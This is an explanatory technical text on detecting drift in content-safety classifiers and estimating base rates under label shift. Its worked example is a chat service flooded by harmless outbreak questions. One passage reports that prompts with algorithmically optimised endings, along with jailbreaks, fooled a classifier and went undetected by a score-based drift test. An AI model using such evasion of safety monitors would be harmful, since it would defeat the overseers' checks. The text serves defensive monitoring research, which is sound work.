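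The share of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose over the same period from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed this partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes and partly to more people sharing such content. It reported little change in most other categories, but the digital rights group SMEX calls this misleading because Meta had also relaxed its rules in January. Posts allowed under the new rules no longer count as violations, even if people see them just as often.

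Later that year the company began to publish the precision of its removals. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, and less than 0.1% of all content was removed by mistake. This is more than AI companies have released about their filters, but global quarterly averages can hide a surge of mistakes about one local event, as with the Lassa questions in Nigeria.

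Meta is gradually giving advanced AI models more of its content enforcement work, partly to respond faster to world events. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company says it deploys a model only after the model has consistently outperformed existing methods in tests, and that people will still make the most complex and consequential decisions. These tests can't include posts about an event that hasn't happened yet, so monitoring after deployment is important. Meta says it tracks each model's accuracy continuously and watches for unexpected changes.

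## Detecting that traffic has changed

An operator can often notice a large surge just by counting flags. In the worked example, the chat service has about 33 flags an hour on a normal day and 191 an hour during the outbreak. The hourly count would rarely exceed 50 by chance, so the operator would notice the change within an hour.

A count of all flags misses events that affect only a few users, such as the 30 extra flags a day on Lassa questions from Nigeria. Counting flags by topic would reveal them, because a topic that normally produces almost no flags would produce 30. But more counts mean more false alarms. An operator who tracks 1,000 topics, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, will have to investigate about ten false alarms a day.

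Flag counts also don't capture changes in scores that stay below the threshold. A test on the scores uses more information and, like a count, needs no true labels.

### A sliding-window test on scores

The operator first saves a sample of scores from a quiet period as a fixed reference. If the reference kept updating, it would absorb the new traffic and hide a gradual change.

The test compares this reference with a sliding window of the most recent scores, for example the last 100. Each new score enters the window and the oldest one leaves. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance measures how much the two sets of scores differ. Write F_ref(s) for the share of reference scores at or below s, and F_win(s) for the same share in the window. The distance is the largest gap between the two shares at any score:

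D = max over s of |F_win(s) − F_ref(s)|.

If 95% of the reference scores are at or below 0.2 but only 70% of the window's scores are, D is at least 0.25.

D is rarely zero even when nothing has changed, because two samples of the same traffic differ by chance, so the operator needs an alarm level. Leong ran the test on 50 quiet streams, recorded the largest D in each, and set the alarm level at the 97th percentile of those 50 values. Using the largest value matters because the test runs after every message, so each stream has hundreds of chances to produce a false alarm.

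A short window fills quickly with new messages, but its scores vary more by chance. In Leong's experiments, alarms came about seven messages sooner with a window of 100 than with one of 200, but there were slightly more false alarms.

Some measures raise many false alarms on small samples. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 daily checks on a standard income dataset, with no change in the data. The population stability index, a measure common in credit scoring, raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 records, but on fewer than two days when each had 200. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every sample size.

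### Results with safety classifiers

Leong tested the sliding window on four safety classifiers: two small models, Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 prompts of a new kind. There were five kinds:

- paraphrases of harmful prompts
- harmful prompts in Singlish, a mixed language of Singapore
- harmful passages inside long texts
- real jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards
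- prompts with endings that an algorithm had optimised to fool a classifier

With 20 repetitions and two window sizes, this made 800 runs. The test succeeded in 694 of them, or 86.8%. A run counted as a success only if the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change set off no alarm. All 800 changed streams eventually set off an alarm, so every failure was a false alarm. With a window of 100, the average delay was about 40 prompts. Averaged over both window sizes, the delay ranged from 24 prompts for one of the small classifiers on jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard on Singlish.

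False alarms occurred on 2.0% to 9.5% of the quiet streams, depending on the classifier, but each stream had only 500 prompts. The chat service in the worked example receives 2,000 times as many messages in a day, so the same settings could cause 40 to 190 false alarms daily. The service would need to set the alarm level on much longer quiet streams or run the test on a small sample of its traffic.

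The most important caveat, which Leong acknowledges, is that the experiment measures how quickly the test detects a change in scores, not whether it detects a loss of accuracy. The reference prompts were harmless and the new prompts were mostly harmful, so even a classifier that scored every prompt correctly would set off the alarm.

An alarm can also fail to go off when a classifier is failing. Leong took 22 prompts whose optimised endings had caused one of the small classifiers to give them low scores. The test on that classifier's scores failed to detect these prompts in 38 of 40 runs, because the classifier scored most of them like ordinary harmless prompts.

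Leong also tried the test on harmless prompts from five sources, including programming and creative writing, to imitate the variety of production traffic. With one classifier, false alarms rose from 4.3% to 23.4% of streams, then fell to 2.6% after Leong reset the alarm level using a sample of the mixed traffic. The quiet streams an operator uses to set the alarm level should therefore include weekends, holidays and exam seasons, so that these don't cause false alarms.

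### When only a small share of traffic changes

The delay of 40 prompts applies only when every prompt after the change is of the new kind. In a real event, most traffic stays the same. If a share ε of messages changes, the share of scores at or below any given value can move by at most ε, so the event can add at most ε to the underlying distance. In the worked example, the outbreak replaces 19,000 of 1,000,000 messages, so it can add at most 0.019 to D. Leong's alarm level for one classifier was 0.29 with a reference of 100 scores and 0.19 with a reference of 500. At either level, the test would practically never respond to the outbreak.

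A larger window solves this for a busy service. With 20,000 messages in the window and a much larger reference, D would exceed 0.01 by chance only about one time in 20. The chat service receives that many messages in half an hour. Repeated testing would require a somewhat higher alarm level, but a level below 0.019 could still detect the change if the new lookalikes score very differently from ordinary messages.

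A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations over time. Its running total rises when scores look unusual and falls when they look normal. In a simulation by Leong, the sliding window reliably detected a lasting change only if it affected at least 20% of prompts. CUSUM detected a change that affected 4% of prompts, but took about 930 prompts. Its reliability on varied traffic is uncertain. In one of Leong's runs with mixed harmless prompts, it raised a false alarm on nearly every stream, and in another its false-alarm rate hardly changed.

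### Sequential detection for prior shift

A test can detect a change faster if the operator knows what kind of change to expect. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (Evans and G'Sell, 2020) presents a CUSUM test for pure prior shift, with dengue fever as the example.

For each patient, the test calculates how much more likely their symptoms are under the new base rate than under the old one. Under prior shift, a calibrated score s is enough to work this out. If the base rate changes from π to π′, the ratio is

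r = s × π′/π + (1 − s) × (1 − π′)/(1 − π).

Suppose the share of patients with dengue rises from 30% to 68%. A patient who scores 0.9 has a ratio of 2.09, and one who scores 0.1 has a ratio of 0.64. The test multiplies the ratios of successive patients, resets the product to 1 whenever it falls below 1, and raises an alarm when it reaches a set level. Three patients in a row who score 0.9 raise the product from 1 to about 9, and a fourth who scores 0.1 reduces it to about 6.

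Evans and G'Sell tested this on records of 5,720 children with fever in three Vietnamese hospitals. They trained a classifier on 1,000 of the children and resampled the rest to simulate the outbreak. The table shows the average number of patients between the start of the outbreak and the alarm, at two alarm levels.

| What the test uses | Delay with a false alarm every 500 patients | Delay with a false alarm every 1,000 patients |
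|---|---|---|
| True diagnoses | 11.7 | 13.6 |
| Classifier scores | 26.3 | 31.7 |
| Classifier scores, general test for any change | 36.2 | 44.6 |
| Yes-or-no verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 | 41.2 | 56.0 |

When the test uses scores, halving the number of false alarms delays detection by only about five patients. The delay is longer when it uses yes-or-no verdicts, because a verdict discards the difference between a score of 0.51 and one of 0.99. The operator doesn't need to know the new base rate exactly, since a version of the test that averaged over new rates between 60% and 80% was just as fast.

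The test depends heavily on the assumption of prior shift. In simulations where the base rate rose from 40% to 70%, the average delay was 29 observations if each class stayed the same. When the classes also moved closer together and finally past each other, the delay rose to 70, then 184, then 541. The test raised a false alarm every 500 observations even when nothing had changed, so a delay of 541 means it had stopped working. The general test took 177 observations in the last case.

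A surge of lookalikes causes the opposite problem by setting off the alarm quickly but for the wrong reason. Suppose the chat service applies this test to its flags and tunes it to detect a tenfold rise in harmful messages. Each flag then roughly doubles the product, and each unflagged message lowers it very slightly. During the outbreak in the worked example, the logarithm of the product would grow more than seven times as fast as during a real tenfold rise in harm, even though the number of harmful messages hadn't changed.

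### Estimating whether verdicts are correct

Two methods from 2026 try to estimate the classifier's mistakes directly. Both train a second model to judge whether the classifier's verdicts are correct.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, use probes that read the classifier's internal activity. Each verdict can be wrong in only one way, so they train one probe to detect harmful content that the classifier called "safe" and another to detect harmless content that it called "unsafe". A language model labels the training examples under the operator's written policy. A CUSUM test for each verdict raises an alarm when the probe flags likely errors unusually often.

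In tests on Llama Guard 3, the alarm had to detect ten categories of harm that the probes had not seen in training. Each run began with 2,000 ordinary items, and the share of items from one new category then rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of traffic. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the classifier's scores also detected the change in all 100, typically at 13.4%. The probes were therefore only slightly faster, and they raised 14 false alarms on 90 quiet streams, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised none.

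The probes have the advantage of indicating which kind of mistake has increased. In the 100 runs, where most of the new mistakes were misses, the first alarm always came from the probe for "safe" verdicts. Sandoval and Topcu also built two streams from harmless items that the classifier wrongly flags, much like a surge of lookalikes. In these streams, the first alarm always came from the probe for "unsafe" verdicts, typically when these items made up 5.7% of traffic.

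This is the best evidence that an alarm without labels can distinguish lookalikes from missed harm, but the test was easy. The harmless items came from the same dataset as the probes' training examples, and all of them were known mistakes. Questions about a new virus may be unlike anything in the probes' training data. A surge may also be much smaller than the one tested. In the worked example, wrongly flagged lookalikes make up only 0.4% of traffic. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that the probes' estimates can lose their calibration when traffic changes, and that they haven't tested the method on changes in live traffic. The method also requires access to the classifier's internals.

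*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, describes a second model that uses a message and the safety classifier's verdict on it to predict whether the verdict is correct. The second model is trained on labelled public examples, so staff don't have to read users' messages, which privacy rules may forbid. It needs only the verdict from the classifier, which the paper calls a guardrail, so the classifier can be another company's product that returns nothing else.

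The researchers collected 13 datasets of jailbreaks, harmful requests and other material, and tested the second model on each dataset after training it on the other 12. The three classifiers they studied gave correct verdicts 58% to 69% of the time, so trusting every verdict would be right equally often. Giving OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ten labelled examples worked best, improving on that baseline by 9 to 26 percentage points. The gain depended on the classifier and how the researchers chose the prompt, and was largest for the weakest classifier.

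These datasets are much harder than everyday traffic. With the weakest classifier, the method did not improve results on OpenOrca, the only dataset with only harmless prompts, probably because there were few mistakes to find. Most real traffic is more like OpenOrca than like a collection of jailbreaks.

The models that gave probabilities were also poorly calibrated on new datasets, and even the best was off by about 20 percentage points on average. In the worked example, the outbreak lowers the classifier's overall accuracy from 99.93% to 99.55%, a change far too small for such a model to measure. Faulkner and colleagues conclude that their method is useful for ranking verdicts by how doubtful they are, but not for estimating overall accuracy. An operator could use the ranking to decide which flags to review first.

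### What an alarm leaves open

Other methods share this difficulty. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data has fallen by more than a chosen margin. The test reliably detected drops of more than 3 percentage points on a set of satellite images. But the paper notes that without assumptions about how the new data differ from the old, nobody can guarantee that the estimates behind the test remain calibrated. Those assumptions are in doubt during a sudden event.

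A calibration alarm is similarly ambiguous. The method in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) can raise an alarm when calibration improves as well as when it gets worse.

Drift tests can also miss a real drop in performance. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision fell from 78% to below 70% while none of the label-free tests gave a reliable signal. A test that used true labels detected the drop soon after it began if the labels arrived immediately, and several steps later if they took a week. With delays of months or years, which the paper considers realistic for mental health outcomes, the test never detected the drop during the simulation.

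### Labelling a random sample

The quickest way to find out what caused an alarm is to have people label a small random sample of flags. In the worked example, 2% of the 4,580 flags are correct if only lookalikes have surged, while 85% are correct if only harmful messages have surged, which would require about 4,300 harmful messages. In a random sample of ten flags, an operator would expect to find no harmful messages in the first case and eight or nine in the second. An operator who infers a surge in harm when at least five of the ten are harmful, and a surge in lookalikes otherwise, would be wrong less than 1% of the time in either case.

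Real events usually mix the two causes, so the operator needs a more precise estimate. To estimate a share p to within a margin h with 95% confidence, the sample size must be about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / h².

The required sample is largest when p is 50%. Even then, 96 flags are enough for a margin of error of 10 percentage points. If each flag takes a specialist three minutes, five specialists can label 100 in an hour.

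| What the operator wants to know | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| Whether lookalikes or harmful messages account for the whole surge | About 10 flags |
| Precision to within 10 percentage points | At most 96 flags |
| Whether harmful messages have doubled from 100 to 200 during a surge of lookalikes | About 530 flags |
| The base rate to within half its value, from all traffic | About 154,000 messages |

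The third row assumes an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, which raises precision only from 2% to 4%.

The sample of flags has to be random, because user complaints overrepresent harmless messages and the highest-scoring flags probably overrepresent harmful ones. Taking at most one flag per conversation also prevents a user who repeats a blocked question from dominating the sample.

*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) describes a test that an operator can check after every label, without fixing the sample size in advance. Suppose the operator suspects that a surge in harm has raised precision from its usual 11% to 85%. Each harmful flag multiplies a running product by 85/11, or about 7.7, and each harmless one multiplies it by 15/89, or about 0.17. If precision is still 11%, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20. Two harmful flags at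 the start would take it to about 60 and confirm that precision has risen. In a surge of harmless lookalikes, the product would almost always shrink towards zero.

Choi stresses that the test supports a proposed correction but doesn't show that the correction is the right size, because a smaller rise in harm could also have produced the result. The operator must also choose the correction before seeing the labels. Choi tested the method only on simulated data.

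Sampling flagged messages does not measure how many harmful messages the classifier misses. On the outbreak day, 10 harmful messages are among the more than 995,000 unflagged ones, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged messages would almost certainly contain none. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest reduces this problem by selecting posts with high risk scores more often, then giving each one less weight in the estimate to compensate. At the same labelling cost, its samples contain 6 to 11 times as many violations. This method helps a chat service only if the harmful messages its classifier misses still score higher than most harmless ones.

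Pinterest uses a language model to label hundreds of thousands of posts a day, with results in under 24 hours. Relying on such labels is risky when harmful material is rare. If 0.1% of posts break a rule and the model wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless posts as violations, the measured rate is about twice the true one. During an outbreak, harmless posts that resemble harmful ones may confuse the labelling model as well as the classifier. Suppose only 2% of the posts the classifier flags are harmful, and the labelling model recognises 90% of those but also labels 5% of the harmless ones harmful. The classifier's measured precision would then be 6.7% instead of 2%.

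The operator can correct for this if people check some of the model's labels. With r for the share of harmful items the model recognises and f for the share of harmless items it wrongly labels harmful, the true share is

(measured share − f) / (r − f).

In the example, this gives (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 2%. Both rates have to be measured on current messages, because the model may have made fewer mistakes before the outbreak. Pinterest treats sudden increases as suspect until it has rerun the labelling and experts have checked the posts that most affect the estimate.

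People can't always decide on a label either, especially when it depends on the user's intent. The estimate should then be a range. If specialists judge 2 of 100 sampled flags harmful and 68 harmless, and can't decide on the other 30, precision in the sample is between 2% and 32%. That range is too wide to show whether harm has doubled, but it rules out a surge made up almost entirely of harmful messages.

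## Estimating the new base rate without labels

Labels arrive slowly during an event, but an operator could immediately count the classifier's flags and use the flagged share as the new base rate. This approach is known as "classify and count". *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) notes that it gives biased results under some kinds of shift. When harm is rare, it can be badly wrong even without a shift. On a normal day in the worked example, it would give a count of 789 harmful messages when the true number is 100. Better methods correct the count using the classifier's known error rates.

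### Inverting the confusion matrix

Some flags come from harmful inputs and the rest from harmless ones. If π′ is the new base rate, then

flag rate = π′ × TPR + (1 − π′) × FPR.

Under pure prior shift, the true-positive and false-positive rates keep the values that the operator measured on old labelled data. The operator can observe the flag rate, so the only unknown is π′:

π′ = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

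Lipton and colleagues call the general version Black Box Shift Estimation because it needs only the classifier's outputs. Epidemiologists had published a forerunner in 1966, but Lipton and colleagues learned of it after submitting their paper.

"Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors" introduces the problem with a pneumonia classifier that flags 0.1% of patients in August and 5% in January. Suppose it catches half of all cases and wrongly flags 0.05% of healthy patients in both months. The share of patients with pneumonia in January is then (5% − 0.05%) / (50% − 0.05%), or 9.9%, nearly twice the share the classifier flags.

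With more than two classes, the error rates form a confusion matrix C. Its entry in row i and column j is the share of inputs from class j that receive output i. If f lists the share of new inputs that receive each output and q lists the unknown class shares, then f = Cq. If C has an inverse, then q = C⁻¹f.

The formula works well on the chat service if the event causes pure prior shift. When harmful messages rise from 100 to 2,000 in a million and the harmless messages keep their usual mix, the service still flags 90% of harmful messages and 0.07% of harmless ones. This produces about 2,498 flags, from which the formula returns the correct base rate of 0.2%.

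Small changes are harder to measure. The number of flags on a normal day has a standard deviation of about 28 from chance, so the estimate of 100 harmful messages has a standard error of about 31. That assumes the operator knows the error rates exactly. If it measured the false-positive rate on 100,000 harmless messages, it would have seen only about 70 false positives, and the uncertainty in that number would by itself give the estimate a standard error of about 93.

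The estimate can be negative. If lookalikes fell from 1,000 to 300 on a quiet day, the service would flag about 650 messages, fewer than harmless messages alone would normally produce. The formula would return −55 harmful messages. Lipton and colleagues replace negative values with zero when they use the estimates to retrain a classifier.

The paper also proves a limit on the method's error, but the proof requires a minimum number of labelled examples, which depends on how well the classifier separates the classes and how common the rarest class is. At a base rate of 0.01%, the minimum is about 200 billion even for a perfect classifier. The method can work with far fewer, but the limit on its error is then not guaranteed.

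Lipton and colleagues advise building a labelled set with equal numbers of examples from each class. About 3,400 examples would satisfy the proof's condition for the chat service. But the 1,700 harmless ones would include only one or two false positives, too few to measure a rate of 0.07%. An operator who expects harm to stay rare should label many more harmless messages than harmful ones.

### The regularized variant

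When labelled examples are few, small errors in the confusion matrix can become large errors in its inverse. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, reduce this problem by pulling the estimate towards no change. They write the ratio of each class's new share to its old share as 1 + θ, so θ is zero for a class whose share hasn't changed. They then choose the θ that minimizes

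‖Cθ − b‖ + Δ‖θ‖,

where b is the difference between the new outputs and those expected without a shift. The first term is small when θ explains the new outputs well. The second penalizes large changes, with a weight Δ that reflects the uncertainty in C. Finally, they multiply θ by a number λ between 0 and 1, which should be small when there are few new inputs.

They tested this by retraining a classifier of handwritten digits with the estimated ratios. With very few new images, the classifier was most accurate without any correction. A partial correction was best with 10 to 500 images, and the full correction was best with more than 1,000.

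A service with a million messages a day has plenty of new traffic, so it needs λ less. A cautious setting would also understate real surges. If harmful messages rose from 100 to 2,000 a day and λ were one half, an otherwise perfect estimate would shrink to 1,050.

### The Saerens method

The confusion matrix treats all flagged inputs alike, whether they score just above the threshold or near 1. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the scores themselves to estimate the base rate that makes the new inputs most likely. Their method assumes that the scores were calibrated on old traffic and that only the base rate has changed.

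Two facts about the new inputs depend on each other. The operator could adjust every score if it knew the new base rate, and it could find the new base rate by averaging the adjusted scores. The method starts from the old base rate π and repeats two steps, a procedure known as expectation-maximization:

1. Adjust each old score s to the current estimate π′: s′ = (s × π′/π) / (s × π′/π + (1 − s) × (1 − π′)/(1 − π)).
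2. Replace π′ with the average of the adjusted scores.

It stops when π′ no longer changes.

Suppose a classifier gives only two scores, which divide inputs into an upper and a lower group. Of 1,000 old inputs, 100 were harmful. The classifier put 90 of these and 90 of the 900 harmless inputs in the upper group, so an input in that group had a 50% chance of being harmful. The lower group contained the other 10 harmful inputs and 810 harmless ones, so an input there had a 1.2% chance of being harmful. After an event, the upper group contains 340 of 1,000 new inputs and the lower group contains 660.

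In the first iteration, π′ equals π, so the scores don't change. Their average is (340 × 0.5 + 660 × 0.0122) / 1,000, or 17.8%.

In the second iteration, the odds of harm for each input rise by a factor of (0.178/0.1) / (0.822/0.9), or 1.95. In the upper group, the odds go from 1 to 1.95, which is a 66.1% chance of harm. In the lower group, the chance rises to 2.4%. The new average is (340 × 0.661 + 660 × 0.0235) / 1,000, or 24.0%.

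| | Score in the upper group | Score in the lower group | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 10% |
| First iteration | 0.500 | 0.012 | 17.8% |
| Second iteration | 0.661 | 0.024 | 24.0% |
| Third iteration | 0.740 | 0.034 | 27.4% |
| After convergence | 0.794 | 0.045 | 30% |

The confusion-matrix formula gives the same answer in one step: (34% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) = 30%.

Saerens and colleagues also describe a test of whether the base rate has changed. It divides the likelihood of the new inputs under the estimated base rate by their likelihood under the old one. If the base rate hasn't changed, twice the logarithm of this ratio should rarely exceed 6.6. In the small example it is 146.

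The researchers trained a small neural network on artificial data with two equally common classes, then varied the share of one class in new samples of 1,000. When the true share was 10%, their method gave an average estimate of 14.7%, compared with 18.1% from the confusion matrix. At 90%, the estimates were 85.6% and 80.9%. The test detected a change in all ten runs at every share other than 50%, and gave no false alarms at 50%.

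Both methods underestimated large shifts. The confusion matrix method probably did worse partly because the researchers measured the matrix on the network's training data, where a network usually makes fewer mistakes than on new data. An operator should measure error rates on held-out examples.

### Why calibration matters

The Saerens method relies on the scores being calibrated probabilities, but neural networks are often overconfident. Alexandari and colleagues compared it with the confusion-matrix methods, both with and without first recalibrating the scores on held-out data.

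Temperature scaling, a common way to recalibrate, divides a network's raw outputs by one number to make all its probabilities more or less extreme. The researchers found that this often left the average score for a class different from the class's true share, so they also added a separate constant for each class. With two classes, the procedure fits two numbers, one that scales the scores and one that shifts them.

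The table shows the median squared error of the estimated ratios of new to old class shares, under large simulated shifts and the largest samples. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The retina images show stages of a diabetic eye disease. The last two methods use average scores for each class instead of yes-or-no verdicts.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Retina images |
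|---|---|---|---|
| Saerens, original scores | 0.0080 | 1.72 | 0.057 |
| Saerens, temperature scaling | 0.0069 | 0.30 | 0.053 |
| Saerens, temperature scaling with class constants | 0.0002 | 0.12 | 0.010 |
| Confusion matrix, original scores | 0.0009 | 0.44 | 0.026 |
| Regularized variant, original scores | 0.0009 | 0.29 | 0.024 |

The Saerens method was the worst of the three on all these tests with the original scores, but the best with the class constants. The confusion-matrix methods gained much less from recalibration because they measure the classifier's errors directly.

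Alexandari and colleagues also recommend using the average recalibrated score on old data as the old base rate, even if the labels give a slightly different figure. Suppose scores in the chat service average 0.05% on normal traffic, although only 0.01% of messages are harmful. If the method starts from 0.01%, its estimate jumps to 0.05% in the first iteration, which looks like a surge even though nothing has changed. Starting from 0.05% keeps the estimate at 0.05%.

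Saerens and colleagues warned that their procedure might settle on a base rate that was only locally optimal. Alexandari and colleagues prove that every local maximum of the likelihood is also a global one, so the starting point doesn't determine how good the final fit is.

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) explains how the two families are related. Sorting inputs by the classifier's verdict and recording how often each verdict is correct is a crude form of calibration. In the small example, the classifier gave only two scores, so the confusion matrix lost no information and both methods returned 30%. With finer scores, the confusion matrix discards the score differences between inputs that receive the same verdict.

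When the researchers gave the maximum-likelihood method only the information in the confusion matrix, it performed about as well as Black Box Shift Estimation. With finely calibrated scores, its squared error was 2 to 10 times lower, so the advantage came from the scores rather than from maximizing likelihood.

Garg and colleagues also prove that the estimate approaches the true base rate as the number of samples grows, provided the scores are calibrated and the confusion matrix is invertible. They split the error into a part due to the limited number of new inputs and a part due to poor calibration. More traffic reduces only the first part. In one of their examples, a classifier chooses between two equally common classes and is right 84% of the time but reports 90% confidence. If one class shrinks to 10% of inputs, the method will estimate its share at about 16%, no matter how many new inputs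 it sees.

The need for calibrated scores is a serious problem for safety classifiers, since few have been shown to produce them. *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment* (Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani) found that the Saerens method helped only with calibrated classifiers and very few classes. Otherwise it often failed to converge and made the estimates worse. A safety classifier usually has few enough classes, but an operator would first have to recalibrate its scores using labelled harmful examples, which may be scarce.

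None of these image collections starts with a class as rare as one in ten thousand. At that base rate, a tiny bias in the scores of harmless messages can affect the estimate more than all the harmful messages combined.

### A refinement from 2025

Standard versions of these methods return a single number without a margin of error. *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) treats both the confusion matrix and the new class shares as uncertain and calculates a range of plausible values for each share. The method also assumes that similar classes, such as cars and buses, have similar shares and error patterns, which makes the estimates for rare classes more stable.

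On CIFAR-10, the differences between estimated and true shares added up to 0.025, compared with 0.052 for the next best method and 0.112 for the plain confusion matrix. The improvement on CIFAR-100 looks even larger, but the total error listed there for the Saerens method is 2.10, and two sets of shares can't differ by more than 2 in total.

For a safety classifier, the range is more useful than the smoothing. Lookalikes resemble harmful messages, so the smoothing would tend to favor estimates that give the two classes similar shares, which is wrong when only the lookalikes surge.

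*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu, 2025) and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, 2026) report further gains on image datasets. Both methods still assume that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same.

### The assumptions during a world event

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues acknowledge that real-world data usually don't satisfy the prior-shift assumption. Disclosing a software flaw could violate it by changing how attackers write. Suppose harmful messages to the chat service rise to 2,000, but the attackers ask about the new flaw in unfamiliar terms and the classifier catches only 45% of them. The classifier then flags about 1,600 messages in total, and the formula gives an estimate of 1,000 harmful messages, half the true number.

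The methods also require a classifier that treats harmful and harmless inputs differently. A classifier that works well overall may not do this on a new topic. Suppose it flags 3% of harmful questions about a newly disclosed flaw and 2% of harmless ones. The formula for that topic divides by the difference between these rates, which is one percentage point, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in the observed flag rate changes the estimated base rate by 10 percentage points.

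Another assumption is that the classifier, its threshold and the definition of harm stay the same. Meta violated this assumption when it lowered its thresholds during the war in Gaza. A lower threshold produces more flags even if the comments don't change, so a formula that uses the old error rates would overestimate the share of hateful comments. An operator who has kept old scores and labels can avoid this by recalculating the error rates at the new threshold.

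When a war brings many photographs of wounded people, the shift may be closer to covariate shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that estimating class shares is generally harder under covariate shift and often requires further assumptions. The estimate is easy, however, if each score was the correct probability for its input, because the average of the new scores is then the new base rate. The Saerens method would still adjust the scores and could make a correct estimate wrong.

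### How a surge of lookalikes misleads the estimate

On the outbreak day in the worked example, lookalikes rise from 1,000 to 20,000 while harmful messages stay at 100. The service has 4,580 flags in a million messages, a flag rate of 0.458%. The two-class formula gives

(0.458% − 0.070%) / (90% − 0.070%) = 0.43%.

The true base rate is 0.01%, so the estimate is 43 times too high. The formula keeps the false-positive rate at 0.07%, although the surge has raised it to 0.45%, so any increase in flags appears as an increase in harm. Overestimating is dangerous here because an operator who believed the estimate might make the filter stricter just as thousands of harmless people began asking about the outbreak.

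Using the classifier's scores improves the estimate a little. The stricter threshold introduced earlier flags 60% of harmful messages, 1% of lookalikes and 0.001% of ordinary ones. The two thresholds together sort messages into three bands. If each band's score is the share of its messages that were harmful on a normal day, the first iteration of the Saerens method estimates about 395 harmful messages. Further iterations make the estimate worse, and it settles at about 3,050, which is 30 times the true number.

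The operator would not notice the problem from a margin of error either. With known error rates, chance variation in the number of flags gives the two-class estimate a 95% range of about 4,170 to 4,460 harmful messages. The range is narrow because the service has so much traffic, and all of it is far above 100.

Regularization also addresses the wrong problem. With λ set to one half, the estimate would still be 22 times too high. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues expect their method to cope with slight departures from prior shift, and they prove a limit on the extra error. For a classifier retrained with the full correction, that limit is 15 percentage points, even though the outbreak looks like a slight departure because it replaces only 1.9% of messages. By comparison, a classifier that never flagged anything would be wrong on only 0.01% of messages.

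The operator can at least check whether prior shift explains the new traffic. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the old labelled data to the estimated class shares and comparing the result with the new inputs. At the Saerens method's estimate of the base rate, the stricter threshold should flag about 1,850 messages, and about 1,590 should score between the two thresholds, but the actual counts are 270 and 4,310. This mismatch rules out pure prior shift but doesn't prove that lookalikes are the cause.

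The check needs at least three bands. With only flagged and unflagged messages, some base rate will match the flag count exactly, so the operator will see nothing wrong. The likelihood test from Saerens and colleagues doesn't replace the check, because it only measures whether a new base rate fits better than the old one. In the outbreak, a base rate of 0.3% fits better than 0.01%, but both fit badly.

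### A repair with three classes

If the operator treats lookalikes as a separate class, the event is prior shift again. The operator then has three unknowns: the numbers of harmful messages (H), lookalikes (L) and ordinary messages. The total and the flag count give only two equations, so many combinations would fit the same traffic. Counting flags at the stricter threshold gives a third equation.

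| | Harmful | Lookalike | Ordinary | Messages on the outbreak day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the stricter threshold | 60% | 1% | 0.001% | 270 |
| Between the thresholds | 30% | 19% | 0.049% | 4,310 |
| Below both | 10% | 80% | 99.95% | 995,420 |

Ordinary messages account for about 490 flags at the usual threshold and 10 at the stricter one. Subtracting them leaves

0.9H + 0.2L = 4,090

0.6H + 0.01L = 260.

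Multiplying the second equation by 20 gives 12H + 0.2L = 5,200. Subtracting the first equation from this leaves 11.1H = 1,110, so H is 100 and L is 20,000, both of which are correct.

The estimate of 100 has a standard error of about 29, even if the operator knows every flag rate exactly. Most of this error comes from chance variation in the 270 flags above the stricter threshold. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a surge to thousands of harmful messages, and it would usually reveal a rise from 100 to 200.

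The larger risk is that the flag rates are wrong. Suppose the outbreak's lookalikes pass the stricter threshold at 2% instead of the 1% measured earlier. That threshold then flags about 200 more of them, for a total of 460 flagged messages. The operator, still assuming 1%, calculates 20 × 460 − 4,090 = 5,110, divides by 11.1, and estimates about 460 harmful messages instead of 100.

One percentage point matters so much because harmful messages are rare and the classifier doesn't separate them from lookalikes well enough. At the stricter threshold, it flags harmful messages at 60 times the rate of lookalikes, but there are 200 lookalikes for every harmful message, so it still flags 200 lookalikes for every 60 harmful messages. A modest error in the estimated number of lookalikes can easily exceed the number of harmful messages the operator is trying to measure.

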